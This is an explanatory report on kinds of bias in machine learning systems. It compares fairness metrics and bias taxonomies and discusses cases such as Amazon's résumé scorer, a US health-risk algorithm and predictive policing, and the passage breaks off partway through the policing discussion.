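# Types of bias in AI systems: where each comes from and what remedies it

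## What does "bias" mean in an AI system, and how is it measured?

Banks use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and phones use them to turn speech into text. Most of these systems rely on machine learning, in which a program extracts patterns from past examples and applies them to new cases. Older software followed rules that a programmer had written. People commonly call a machine learning system biased when it makes more mistakes about one group of people than about another, or gives one group worse results. The field that studies this problem is called algorithmic fairness. Its questions are older than the technology; psychometricians have studied the fairness of educational tests since the 1960s.

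*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) calls the term "bias" overloaded because the popular press has come to use it for models that perform unjustifiably differently across disadvantaged groups, while statisticians and computer scientists were already using it in other ways.

In statistics, an estimate is biased if its average over many samples differs from the true value. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the *Introduction* to *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2019), imagine that Amazon's predicted delivery times were always a few hours too early. The predictions would be statistically biased, but the error would not necessarily affect one group of customers more than another.

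In machine learning, bias has a second technical sense, inductive bias, which a system needs in order to generalize from examples. Gordon and desJardins quote the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 defined it as any basis for preferring one generalization to another beyond "strict consistency with the instances". For example, if the inputs 1, 2 and 3 go with the outputs 2, 4 and 6, the rule "double the input" fits, but so does "double the input x, then add (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)", because the extra term is zero at all three points. For an input of 4 the two rules give 8 and 14, and the examples provide no basis for choosing between them. Preferring the simpler rule is an inductive bias. Without any such preference, a learner could only repeat the examples it had already seen.

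The third sense is the unfair treatment of a group. From here on, this report uses "bias" to mean something in the data, the learning method or the use of a system that makes the system work worse for a group or treat that group less favourably. It calls the measured difference between groups a "disparity", a term that implies nothing about cause or fairness.

A system can be free of statistical bias and still be unfair. Mitchell and colleagues consider what would happen if we could measure crime perfectly instead of counting arrests. The data would then be statistically unbiased, but crime rates would still reflect social injustice, including decisions about what the law counts as a crime. A model that accurately reproduced those rates would perpetuate that injustice.

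### From the world to a decision

Developers make choices at each stage of building and deploying an AI system, and any of these choices can lead the system to treat groups differently. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) object that the common explanation, "biased data", covers too many separate problems to help anyone fix them. Published taxonomies of bias mostly attach their categories to these stages. A bank that wants a model for loan applications would go through them roughly as follows.

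The bank first has to choose a target, the outcome to predict. It wants to know who is creditworthy, but creditworthiness, unlike height, is not an inherent property of a person. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe it as a construct that lenders made up for their own purposes. The bank therefore needs a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for creditworthiness, such as whether a borrower repaid on time. A poor choice of target does more damage than most poor choices because it affects every prediction.

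Sampling comes next. The bank has repayment records only for people it lent to. Applicants it turned down are missing from the data, even though the finished model will be used to assess people like them.

Each record needs features (what the bank knows about the applicant) and a label (the correct answer). Mitchell and colleagues point out that some credit records count only loans from formal banks. Immigrant communities have historically done more of their borrowing informally, so those records understate how reliably people in these communities repay. In other applications, people supply the labels. A company that trains a hiring model on performance reviews also trains it on any prejudices that shaped the managers' reviews.

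During training, an algorithm adjusts the model so that its predictions match the labels as closely as possible, usually on average over all the examples. The developers choose the type of model and the features, and different types of model can produce different gaps between groups. The developers then evaluate the model on test data kept out of training. If the test data contain few members of some group, errors on that group will hardly show in the results.

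The model normally outputs a score, such as a 30% risk of default, and somebody must set the threshold above which the bank refuses the loan. *Classification*, a later chapter of *Fairness and Machine Learning*, shows that the best threshold is 50% if both kinds of mistake cost the same. If refusing a good borrower costs much more than lending to a bad one, the threshold should be higher.

The last stage is use, when a loan officer may follow the score, override it or misread it. The officer's options matter too. A bank that considers only granting or refusing the loan requested never finds out whether a longer loan at a lower rate would have worked. Decisions also affect the next dataset, since an applicant who gets no loan builds up no history of repaying one.

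### Counting errors by group

Suppose the bank tests its model by lending to 1,100 applicants regardless of their scores, so that it learns which of them default. The model flags the people it predicts will default. The numbers here are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and defaulted (true positives) | 180 | 12 |
| Flagged, but repaid (false positives) | 60 | 12 |
| Not flagged, but defaulted (false negatives) | 20 | 8 |
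| Not flagged, and repaid (true negatives) | 740 | 68 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of people in a group for whom the predicted event happens. It is 20% in both groups, because 200 of 1,000 people defaulted in group A and 20 of 100 in group B.

The false positive rate is the share of people the model wrongly flags among those for whom the predicted event did not happen. In group A, 800 people repaid and the model flagged 60 of them, or 7.5%. In group B, 80 people repaid and the model flagged 12 of them, or 15%. A reliable borrower in group B is therefore twice as likely to be refused as one in group A.

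Among people for whom the event happened, the false negative rate is the share the model fails to flag. It is 10% in group A (20 of 200) and 40% in group B (8 of 20).

Positive predictive value is the share of people the model flagged who actually defaulted. It is 75% in group A (180 of 240) and 50% in group B (12 of 24).

It helps to check which outcome counts as "positive", because the convention varies and *Classification* calls it a frequent source of confusion. Here the positive outcome is a default, so a false positive means a good borrower is refused a loan. In a hiring model the positive outcome is usually a good employee, so a false negative means a deserving applicant is rejected.

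A model's scores are calibrated if each score matches how often the event happens among the people who receive it. Of the people who receive a score of 75%, for example, the event should happen to 75%. Suppose the bank's model gave that score to everyone it flagged. The score is exactly right for group A, where 75% defaulted, but much too high for group B, where only 50% did. Across both groups, 192 of the 264 flagged people defaulted, or 73%, so a bank that checked only the total would find little wrong.

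The same thing happens with accuracy. The model is right about 1,000 of the 1,100 applicants, or 91%. It is right about 92% of group A and 80% of group B, but group B is so small that its errors barely change the average. The overall figure is even more misleading for missed defaults, where the false negative rate is under 13% overall but 40% in group B. Figures for small groups are also less certain. The 40% is based on only 20 people, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 64%, so the bank can be fairly sure that group B fares worse on this measure but much less sure how much worse.

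Speech recognition needs a different measure, because a transcript can be partly right. The usual one is the word error rate, which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken. Suppose someone dictates "she paid the rent on Friday" and the software writes "she played rent on a Friday". It has substituted "played" for "paid", dropped "the" and inserted "a", which makes three errors in six spoken words, a word error rate of 50%. The measure counts every error equally, even though "played" changes the meaning of the sentence and the extra "a" does not. The rate can also exceed 100% if the software inserts enough words.

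### Refused loans and demeaning stereotypes

Counts like these work well for harms of allocation, in which a system withholds an opportunity or resource from a group, such as a loan, a job interview or release before trial. Researchers distinguish these from harms of representation, in which a system demeans a group or reinforces a stereotype about it. Suresh and Guttag illustrate both with a search engine that showed more advertisements about criminal records when people searched for African American names. The advertisements would spread a racial stereotype even if nobody acted on them, and they would also cause a harm of allocation if a lender rejected an applicant because of them.

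This division is incomplete. The online teaching text *Algorithmic Fairness* adds quality-of-service harm, in which a product fails more often for some people, as when speech recognition works poorly for users whose disability affects the clarity of their speech. This kind of harm shows up in error rates, but stereotypes mostly do not, because there may be no correct answer to count an error against. Most mathematical definitions of fairness concern classification and decisions, so they cover allocation but not representation.

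Developers can therefore test for one kind of bias and neglect the other, and in practice they do. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) graded 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders, on a scale from 0 (no evaluation reported) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result). Meta's reports averaged 1.5 on stereotypes and representational harm but 0.75 on unequal performance across groups. Mistral's showed the opposite pattern, averaging 0.27 and 1.36. Across all seven social impacts studied, developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. The grades measure how much evaluators disclosed, so a detailed report of a poor test can still score well. One employee of a commercial developer told the researchers that bias is "not a priority right now" and that the company downplays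 it in the current political climate.

### Why a disparity is not yet a verdict

In 2016 an investigation found that in many US cities White residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon replied that it had chosen the areas for cost and efficiency, and that race was not an explicit factor. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan ask whether such a disparity is justified and whether it does harm. Amazon's reply addresses only the first question. American neighbourhoods have a long history of racial segregation, and a service that follows the same boundaries may help to perpetuate the inequality. If Amazon had favoured ZIP codes that end in an odd digit, the disparity would have been just as real, but hardly anyone would have objected, because odd and even ZIP codes have no such history.

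Unequal error rates call for similar care, partly for a mathematical reason. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible model, with unlimited and representative data, will generally perform differently across groups whose circumstances differ. Suppose that 5% of applicants with a steady income default and 40% of those with an irregular income do, whichever group they belong to. If the bank knows only which type of income each applicant has, its most accurate prediction is that everyone will repay. That prediction is wrong for 12% of applicants in a group where 80% have a steady income, and for 33% in a group where only 20% do. The model treats applicants with the same type of income identically, so the whole gap comes from the difference in incomes between the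 groups.

Pfohl and colleagues propose reweighting the whole population to match the group's mix of incomes, then comparing the errors. If the reweighted population and the group both have an error rate of 33%, income accounts for the gap. If the group's rate is 40% instead, income doesn't explain the additional seven percentage points.

They tried the method on US census data, comparing racial and ethnic groups. In predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000, the recorded features accounted for much of the difference in performance between groups. In predicting enrolment in public health insurance, the features generally did not account for the difference, and adding race and ethnicity to the model improved its predictions for nearly every group. So the same features could be related to the outcome differently in different groups.

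Pfohl and colleagues set out the check's limits. A badly built model can pass it, because a model that handles irregular incomes poorly for everyone shows no leftover gap between groups. The check can also mislead if the data leave out part of the population, as the bank's records leave out everyone it refused. Even a gap that income explains completely may be unjust if incomes differ because of past discrimination.

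Equal figures for two groups, like unequal ones, do not establish whether a system is biased. *Classification* describes a company that hires the same share of applicants from two groups, but selects carefully from one and carelessly from the other. The carelessly chosen employees then do worse on average, so the company's own hiring gives their group a bad track record.

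## Which taxonomies are in use, and how do their categories correspond?

Suresh and Guttag use an example of two imaginary engineers to argue for sorting biases by source. One is building a smile detector that misses women's smiles more often than men's. She collects images of women until the dataset has as many women as men, and the detector gets better at recognizing women's smiles. Her co-worker is building a model to predict which job candidates are suitable, and it approves far fewer women than men. He tries her fix and adds many more records of women, but his model behaves as before.

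The smile detector had been trained on too few examples of women. The hiring model had been trained on ratings of earlier candidates, given by people who had marked women down. Suppose they took half a point off every woman's rating. A model trained on ten thousand of these ratings would learn that penalty more precisely than one trained on a hundred. The co-worker needed different labels and could not get them by collecting more records from the same raters.

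Two engineers can both have "biased data" when only one of them should collect more, so the phrase doesn't identify the remedy. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) replaces an earlier example of a smile detector with a model that misses heart attacks in women, where the wrong remedy could lead to deaths.

### What each scheme divides by

In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published the oldest scheme still in common use. It covers computer systems in general and divides biases by when they arise. Pre-existing bias is present in society, or in the designers' attitudes, before anyone builds the system. Technical bias comes from the design and its limitations. Emergent bias appears only in use, for example when a system's users differ from those its designers had in mind. Critical Race Digital Studies' *Types of Bias*, a guide for non-specialists,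 still covers emergent bias before turning to newer categories.

*Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) defines bias as deviation from a standard, which may be statistical, moral or legal, and names five sources. Training data bias comes from the examples the system learns from. Algorithmic focus bias comes from using information that the system should ignore, or ignoring information that it should use. Algorithmic processing bias comes from the algorithm itself, as when developers deliberately choose a statistically biased estimator because it is more reliable on small samples. Transfer context bias arises when people apply a system outside the setting it was built for, and interpretation bias arises when they misread its output.

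Under this definition, a bias can be good. Danks and London imagine developers who train a system for allocating healthcare on data that show a fairer population than the real one. The data are statistically biased, but the developers chose them so that the system's decisions would be morally unbiased. Most other taxonomies cover only harmful biases.

Suresh and Guttag divide by stage of development. Their 2019 version has six categories:

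- Historical bias is already present in the world that the data record.
- Representation bias means too little data on some of the people the model will serve.
- Measurement bias arises when a feature or label is a poor proxy, or a poorer one for some groups than for others.
- Aggregation bias comes from fitting one model to groups that need different ones.
- Evaluation bias comes from test data or performance measures that don't match the intended use.
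- Deployment bias comes from using or interpreting the finished model inappropriately.

The 2021 version adds learning bias, for modelling choices that widen the gaps in performance between groups.

The most cited scheme, from a 2021 survey by Ninareh Mehrabi and colleagues, groups biases by whether they involve the data, the algorithm or the user. In *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026) found 7,820 citations of the survey on Google Scholar in October 2025, against 875 for Suresh and Guttag's 2021 paper.

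Two schemes come from standards bodies. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued Special Publication 1270 in 2022, with three categories: systemic bias, which lies in institutions and their practices; statistical and computational bias, which lies in data and models; and human bias, which lies in people's thinking. Vakali and Tantalaki (2024), in *Rolling in the deep of cognitive and AI biases*, describe how NIST pictures these as an iceberg. Computational bias is the visible tip, and researchers have paid too little attention to the human and systemic biases under the water. A 2021 technical report from the international standards organizations ISO and IEC, TR 24027, divides the sources of unwanted bias into human cognitive bias, data bias and bias introduced by engineering decisions. It therefore splits NIST's statistical and computational category in two and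 has no main heading for institutions.

Because these taxonomies classify bias by different criteria, one flaw can have a different name in each, even when everyone agrees on what went wrong. The unfair ratings in the hiring example are pre-existing bias for Friedman and Nissenbaum, training data bias for Danks and London, measurement bias for Suresh and Guttag, and human bias for NIST.

### The shorter lists that practitioners use

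Companies and online courses usually list a handful of types with familiar names, which do not always mean what they mean in the research literature. *What Is AI Bias?*, from the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks, lists four. Data bias means gaps or skew in a dataset, algorithmic bias comes from choices in the design of the model, and interaction bias comes from user input and feedback loops. The fourth, "societal/representation bias", means cultural or institutional inequities, which is close to what Suresh and Guttag call historical bias. They use "representation bias" for a shortage of data on some people, which would fall under Palo Alto Networks' data bias. A course from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, avoids the confusion by listing representation bias as one of several data biases.

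Other lists count the people who build the system as a source of bias. Coursera's *Understanding AI Bias* has a category for human bias and says that a software development team's unconscious biases can lead to bias in an algorithm. Its example is a company that wants to sell a product worldwide but trains it only on data from the United States. The reference publisher EBSCO goes further and describes algorithmic bias in general as "rooted in the perspectives" of the computer scientists who design, test and refine the technology, although it also mentions flawed datasets.

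"Algorithmic bias" has at least two meanings. In the narrow sense, it is disparity that the objective, model, training method or compression adds while the data stay the same. In the broad sense, it covers almost any unfairness in a system. *What is algorithmic bias?*, an IBM explainer by Jonker and Rogers (2024), uses the term for systematic errors that produce unfair or discriminatory outcomes. Uxcel's *AI Bias in Practice*, a lesson for product designers, defines it as "systematic and unfair differences" in how a model treats different groups. Both definitions are broad because they describe a result that a shortage of data could produce as easily as a badly chosen algorithm. Another IBM page, *What is data bias?*, gives the broad meaning to "AI bias" instead and distinguishes it from both data bias and algorithmic bias.

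The choice of label can lead a team to the wrong remedy. Between 2014 and 2017, Amazon developed a résumé-scoring system trained on a decade of its hiring decisions. The system came to treat the word "women's" as a sign that an applicant would be rejected, even in the name of a chess club. Amazon removed the gendered terms, but the model picked up other proxies for an applicant's sex, and the company abandoned the project. Coursera calls this algorithmic bias, because the algorithm picked up on the proxies. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call it historical bias, because the data accurately recorded whom Amazon had hired. Historical bias is the more useful label, because a different algorithm trained to reproduce the same decisions would probably have picked up similar proxies. A team that took "algorithmic bias" literally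 could have spent months replacing an algorithm that was working as intended.

"Outcome bias" has no settled definition in AI. Psychologists use the term for judging a decision by how it turned out, as when people call a sensible bet foolish because it lost. In lists of AI biases, it normally means that groups get unequal results. Holistic AI's *Step 1*, part of a guide to assessing systems for bias, describes a similar idea without using the term. It defines bias as prejudice in a system's decisions that systematically disadvantages a person or group. One of its tests is equality of outcome, under which an employer might have to hire the same percentage of applicants from every group.

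The table matches the types on these lists to those in five of the research and standards schemes. Suresh and Guttag published two of the matches. They connect pre-existing bias with historical bias when pre-existing bias refers to social stereotypes that appear in datasets, and they place data labelers' cognitive biases under measurement bias. The other matches are based on the definitions and are approximate. Mehrabi's three groups correspond roughly to data, algorithmic and deployment bias.

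| Type on the short lists | Friedman and Nissenbaum | Danks and London | Suresh and Guttag | NIST | ISO/IEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data bias | Pre-existing | Training data | Historical, representation, measurement | Systemic; statistical and computational | Data |
| Representation bias | No close match | Training data | Representation | Statistical and computational | Data |
| Algorithmic bias (narrow sense) | Technical | Algorithmic focus, algorithmic processing | Aggregation, learning | Statistical and computational | Engineering decisions |
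| Deployment or interaction bias | Emergent | Transfer context, interpretation | Deployment | Human; statistical and computational | Human cognitive |
| Team-related bias | Pre-existing | None | None | Human | Human cognitive |
| Outcome bias | None | None | None | None | None |

Evaluation bias has no row because the short lists have no category for it, which is a gap. Vakali and Tantalaki give the example of a smile detector trained on too few Asian faces and then tested on a benchmark with the same shortage. The detector would work badly for Asian users, but its developers would not see the problem in the test results.

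### One defect, four labels

A single defect can fit several categories in a list such as "data, algorithmic, outcome, representation and team-related bias". Suppose that everyone on a development team lives in the United States, the team collects its training images there, and the product makes more mistakes in India. Four of the five categories apply. "Outcome bias" describes the higher error rate in India, and "team-related bias" describes a possible reason why nobody thought of collecting Indian images. "Data bias" and "representation bias" both describe the missing images, because representation bias is a kind of data bias.

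Dignum and Bensch, in *Bias in Machine Learning*, distinguish bias in the steps that produce a model from bias in the finished model. Concerns about discrimination are usually about the finished model. Bias in a step may or may not affect that model, and the effect can be good or bad. Inductive bias, for example, is a preference that every learner needs. On this account, a team that finds "outcome bias" has something to explain, and the other labels are possible explanations.

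Vakali and Tantalaki trace mental shortcuts that psychologists have documented to things a developer might do, and trace each of those actions to one of seven AI biases. For example, people tend to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which Tversky and Kahneman named the availability heuristic. Developers who think this way may settle for whatever dataset is at hand, which results in representation bias. Developers' shortcuts are therefore a cause of the other types of bias and don't belong on the same list. The mapping is theoretical, and Vakali and Tantalaki did not measure how often these shortcuts lead to biased systems.

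Representation bias is also easy to confuse with representational harm. Representation bias is a shortage of data, while representational harm is the demeaning or stereotyping of a group, and either can occur without the other. Suresh and Guttag's heart attack model had too few examples of women, so it missed women's heart attacks, which is dangerous but isn't stereotyping. Their example of historical bias involves stereotyping without a shortage of data. A program learns word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that encode the meanings of words, from large bodies of text. In many of them, "nurse" sits closer to words for women and "engineer" closer to words for men. That text mentions women constantly, so a shortage of data can't explain these associations, and more text of the same kind would repeat them.

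In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) list biases and harms separately. Their five biases are representation, measurement, algorithmic, evaluation and deployment bias. Their five harms are lost opportunities or resources, poorer service, damage to personal relationships and well-being, representational harm, and damage to society as a whole. They wrote short scenarios about biased systems for diagnosing disease and for hiring, then asked human participants and a large language model which harms each bias might cause. The answers varied with the setting and the role of the person affected. Because the cases were imagined, the answers can't establish how often a given bias leads to a given harm, but they are a reason not to assume that each bias corresponds to a single harm.

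### Researchers use the word differently too

Jarrahi and colleagues studied what AI researchers mean by "bias". They searched for papers published after 2000 with the word in the title, abstract or keywords, and narrowed the results to 6,520 articles on AI. They then ran the abstracts through a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to appear together. The model produced 39 topics, of which 24 were stable when they ran it again. Human coders removed six of those as incoherent or irrelevant, leaving 18.

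The researchers sorted these topics into four themes, with five topics on algorithms, six on particular applications such as medicine and computer vision, four on data, and three on social and ethical questions. The meaning of "bias" varies widely. In work on neural networks, a bias is one of the numbers that training adjusts to make the network more accurate. In magnetic resonance imaging, a "bias field" is a smooth distortion that appears especially in images from older scanners. Search engine researchers sometimes add bias on purpose, for example by making a summary lean towards the words in the user's query, because this improves the results.

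Jarrahi and colleagues conclude that the research community needs a more cohesive understanding of bias, and that the standard typologies should expand to cover its range of meanings. The variety they found is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because their search collected papers that contained the word "bias", which has several unrelated technical senses. For example, an engineer who corrects a bias field, which is a distortion in scanner images, is working on a different problem from a researcher who studies discrimination in hiring, so a taxonomy of unfairness doesn't need a category for scanner distortion.

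Mixing meanings matters more when the meanings are similar. In research on language, Jarrahi and colleagues found that "representational bias" covers both a shortage of data, the underrepresentation of marginalized voices, and a harm, the reproduction of stereotypes. They also describe a large body of work on imbalanced datasets, in which a "minority class" is any rare category, such as an unusual type of attack on a computer network. A standard remedy is oversampling, which gives the rare category more weight by repeating its examples or adding new ones. The first engineer did something similar for her smile detector, but oversampling women in the hiring data would repeat her co-worker's mistake.

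Jarrahi and colleagues place this work on imbalance in their algorithmic theme, although most of the other schemes would treat a shortage of examples as a data problem. They also link measurement bias to both their algorithmic and data themes. Their literature review therefore separates data from algorithm differently than the schemes it reviews.

Established terms also vary between sources, so readers have to check how each source defines them. According to Dignum and Bensch, part of what Suresh and Guttag call representation bias is elsewhere called sampling bias, selection bias or population bias. Dignum and Bensch use "measurement bias" as epidemiologists do, for faulty instruments and observer errors. They class the decision to predict "creditworthiness", and the choice of what counts as evidence of it, as specification bias. Suresh and Guttag use "learning bias" for modelling choices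 that widen disparities, while Dignum and Bensch use it as another name for inductive bias.

### What the 2026 schemes add

The older schemes mostly assume a model that receives an input and returns a prediction. Many current systems look up documents before answering, and some keep notes about a user between conversations. Darapaneni and colleagues add a category for each of these two features.

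Retrieval bias arises when the component that finds documents favours subjects, groups and languages that are already well covered. Darapaneni and colleagues give the example of someone who asks about a government benefit in Santali, a language spoken in India. The system may answer from an English circular or find nothing. Changing the language model would not help much, because the problem is in the material that reaches it. They recommend checking what the document collection covers.

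Memory bias arises when a system infers something about a person and stores it. If an assistant once guessed that a user was "likely low income", that guess may influence every later conversation. The user can't ask anyone to correct the original record, because no record listed them as low income.

The retrieval and memory categories both describe plausible failures that are hard to place in the older schemes, but there is little evidence for them so far. Darapaneni and colleagues cite a finding that models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long input during retrieval, but this is not a difference between groups. They also describe the memory failure but cite no measured case of it.

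Their list also shows how schemes change as people borrow them. They credit "seven classical sources" to Suresh and Guttag but list eight, because they drop evaluation bias and add labelling and feedback bias. Labelling bias comes from the people who assign labels, so Suresh and Guttag would count it as measurement bias. Separating it has some merit, since a team can recruit a wider range of labellers without changing the quantity it predicts. Dropping evaluation bias is harder to defend, because a team with a poor test set may never discover the other biases.

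In *The Gold in Bias*, Maghool and Ceravolo (2026) classify each bias in four ways: by its source, by the stage at which it emerges, by the technical or methodological flaw responsible, and by the kind of evidence that would reveal it. The sources are societal prejudices, human subjectivity and technical limitations, which give rise to four broad kinds of bias: social bias, data representation bias, measurement and decision bias, and usage bias. A kind can have more than one source. Usage bias, for instance, may arise because people misuse a system out of their own preconceptions, or because its interface is too opaque for them to use it responsibly.

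This deals with the main weakness of the short lists, since a cause and the bias it produces no longer have to be alternatives in the same list. The stages also include pre-training, in which a generative model learns from a huge general dataset, and fine-tuning, in which developers adapt it to particular tasks. The scheme is complex, however. Maghool and Ceravolo cover 30 types of bias, 16 methods of verification and 20 countermeasures, and a small team with a deadline may well prefer a list short enough to remember.

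### Does it matter that the categories overlap?

Every scheme described here has some overlap between its categories. Suresh and Guttag write that theirs are "not mutually exclusive" and that one application could have any combination of them. They think identifying each problem separately still makes it less confusing and easier to tackle.

Applying more than one label to a system makes sense when it has several flaws. A hiring model, for example, might have been trained on data with too few women and also on unfair ratings. Each label then describes a separate flaw that needs its own remedy.

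The answer is less convincing when a single flaw fits two categories. Danks and London discuss a self-driving car designed for the whole United States. If its training data come only from Pittsburgh, it may learn local driving customs and perform badly elsewhere, which is training data bias. If someone ships the car to Britain, where people drive on the left, its failures there are transfer context bias. But if the developers had intended it for worldwide use, Danks and London would arguably count the same failures in Britain as training data bias. The car, its data and its mistakes could be identical in both cases, so the category would depend on what the developers intended.

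The distinction still matters because it affects who should act. Developers who promised a car for the whole world need to collect data from British roads, but if they promised one only for the United States, whoever shipped it to Britain should take it off the road. Telling these cases apart requires a statement of where the system should work and for whom, because the model and its data don't show this. Danks and London note that developers often don't provide such a statement.

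## How does bias get into data, and when does more data remove it?

In Suresh and Guttag's example, collecting more images of women fixed the smile detector, but collecting more records of women didn't help the hiring model. This is because more data reduces chance error, which occurs when a small sample happens to include unusual people, but not systematic error, which occurs when the collection method pushes every sample in the same direction.

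Suppose 20% of a group's loan applicants would default, and a bank tries to estimate that figure. The typical chance error is 8 percentage points with a random sample of 25 applicants and 0.8 points with a random sample of 2,500. But suppose the bank has records only for applicants it approved, and 10% of those defaulted. With a million such records, the bank would be confident in an estimate very close to 10%, which is half the true figure.

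### An unequal past, accurately recorded

Historical bias remains even when the data are complete and correct, so collecting more of the same data can't remove it. The usual example is Amazon's abandoned résumé scorer, which learned from past candidates' résumés, rated applicants from one to five stars, and showed bias against women. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, who spoke to five people familiar with the project.

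The models gave little weight to skills that most technical applicants listed, such as programming languages. They favoured applicants who described themselves with verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured", and marked down graduates of two women's colleges.

Most of the résumés used to train Amazon's hiring tool came from men because men dominated the industry. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, argues that a tool that looks for résumés like those in its training data is almost certain to reproduce the existing workforce. Another decade of résumés from the same industry would have repeated the pattern. The added data might even have strengthened it, because a model needs many examples to learn from a rare term such as the name of a small college.

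Documentation of this well-known case is limited. Dastin's sources were anonymous, and he gives no scores by sex, so the size of the disparity is unknown. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Besides being biased, the tool often recommended unqualified people, and its results were close to random by the time Amazon closed the project.

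### Too few records of some people

More data can help when bias comes from unequal sampling. Suppose a dataset has 9,800 records from group A and 200 from group B. Expanding it tenfold from the same source gives 98,000 and 2,000. Group B's share is still 2%, but a model flexible enough to fit both groups now has 2,000 examples from group B to learn from. The developers could have reached that number by collecting 1,800 more records from group B alone, instead of 90,000 from both groups. Face datasets and datasets for low-resource languages have this kind of shortage.

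More records from the same source don't remove bias if that source leaves out relevant people. A bank's repayment records, for instance, leave out everyone it refused a loan. The bank would have to change how it samples, for example by lending to a small random selection of the people it would normally refuse.

Developers who can't find more real examples sometimes generate synthetic ones. Karri and Mallireddy (2025), in *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems*, used a large language model to rewrite short English sentences with the gender changed, turning "he could pay with cash" into "she could pay with cash". When they trained a classifier on the larger set, the performance gap between genders fell from 7.2% to 1.9%, and accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.1%. A simpler method, which only swapped the gendered words, cut the gap to 0.7% but lowered accuracy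 to 95.6%.

This worked on sentences where changing the gender did not change the right answer. In medical records it often would. Replacing "man" with "woman" in a description of a heart attack produces a female patient with a man's symptoms, but a model that misses heart attacks in women needs to learn how women's symptoms differ.

### Health costs in place of health needs

Measurement bias can remain however much data is collected, because the problem is what the records measure. The best-documented case is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) draws on data that outsiders rarely get: the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted and what later happened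 to the patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The researchers compared the health of Black and White patients who had the same score.

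Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same scores. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing the healthiest White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

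The algorithm did not use race, and it was well calibrated for predicting the cost of a patient's care. At the median score, care in the following year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients, so an auditor who checked only costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

The bias came from using cost as a proxy for need. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All of the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues list other obstacles to care, including transport, work, childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' own prejudices. Patients who need treatment and don't get it have lower costs, and the algorithm scored patients with low costs as healthy. Predicting cost more accurately would therefore not have removed the bias. The manufacturer found the same pattern when it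 repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target. None of the three used race as an input.

| Target | Share of Black patients in the highest-risk 3% | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
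| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients, to 26.7%. It also made predictions of total cost less accurate, which matters to an insurer trying to save money but much less to a programme meant to help sick people. The share is well below the simulated 46.5%, partly because the simulation used patients' actual health, which can't be known in advance.

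The researchers also worked with the manufacturer to replace the cost target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. In the national data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The new target reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Doctors had corrected much less of the bias. Of the patients who eventually entered the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among people with similar scores.

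A count of chronic conditions is a proxy too. Someone who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed diabetes. If that happens more often to Black patients, the count understates their needs, and the true gap is larger than the measured one.

### Arrests in place of crime

Police have no complete record of crime, so software that predicts crime relies on arrests and reports. Criminal risk scores such as COMPAS have the same problem. In predictive policing, the predictions also affect the data collected later.

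*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use. The estimates came from applying a national health survey to a simulated population with the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many as the areas outside them.

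Lum and Isaac then gave the police records to an algorithm published by PredPol, one of the largest vendors of such software. The algorithm gives each place a baseline crime rate and temporarily raises the predicted rate there after each recorded crime, somewhat as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. Over a simulated year, it would have sent police to target Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. They also tested what would happen if extra patrols led police to record 20% more crime wherever they went. The algorithm's predictions became steadily more concentrated in the places it had already picked.

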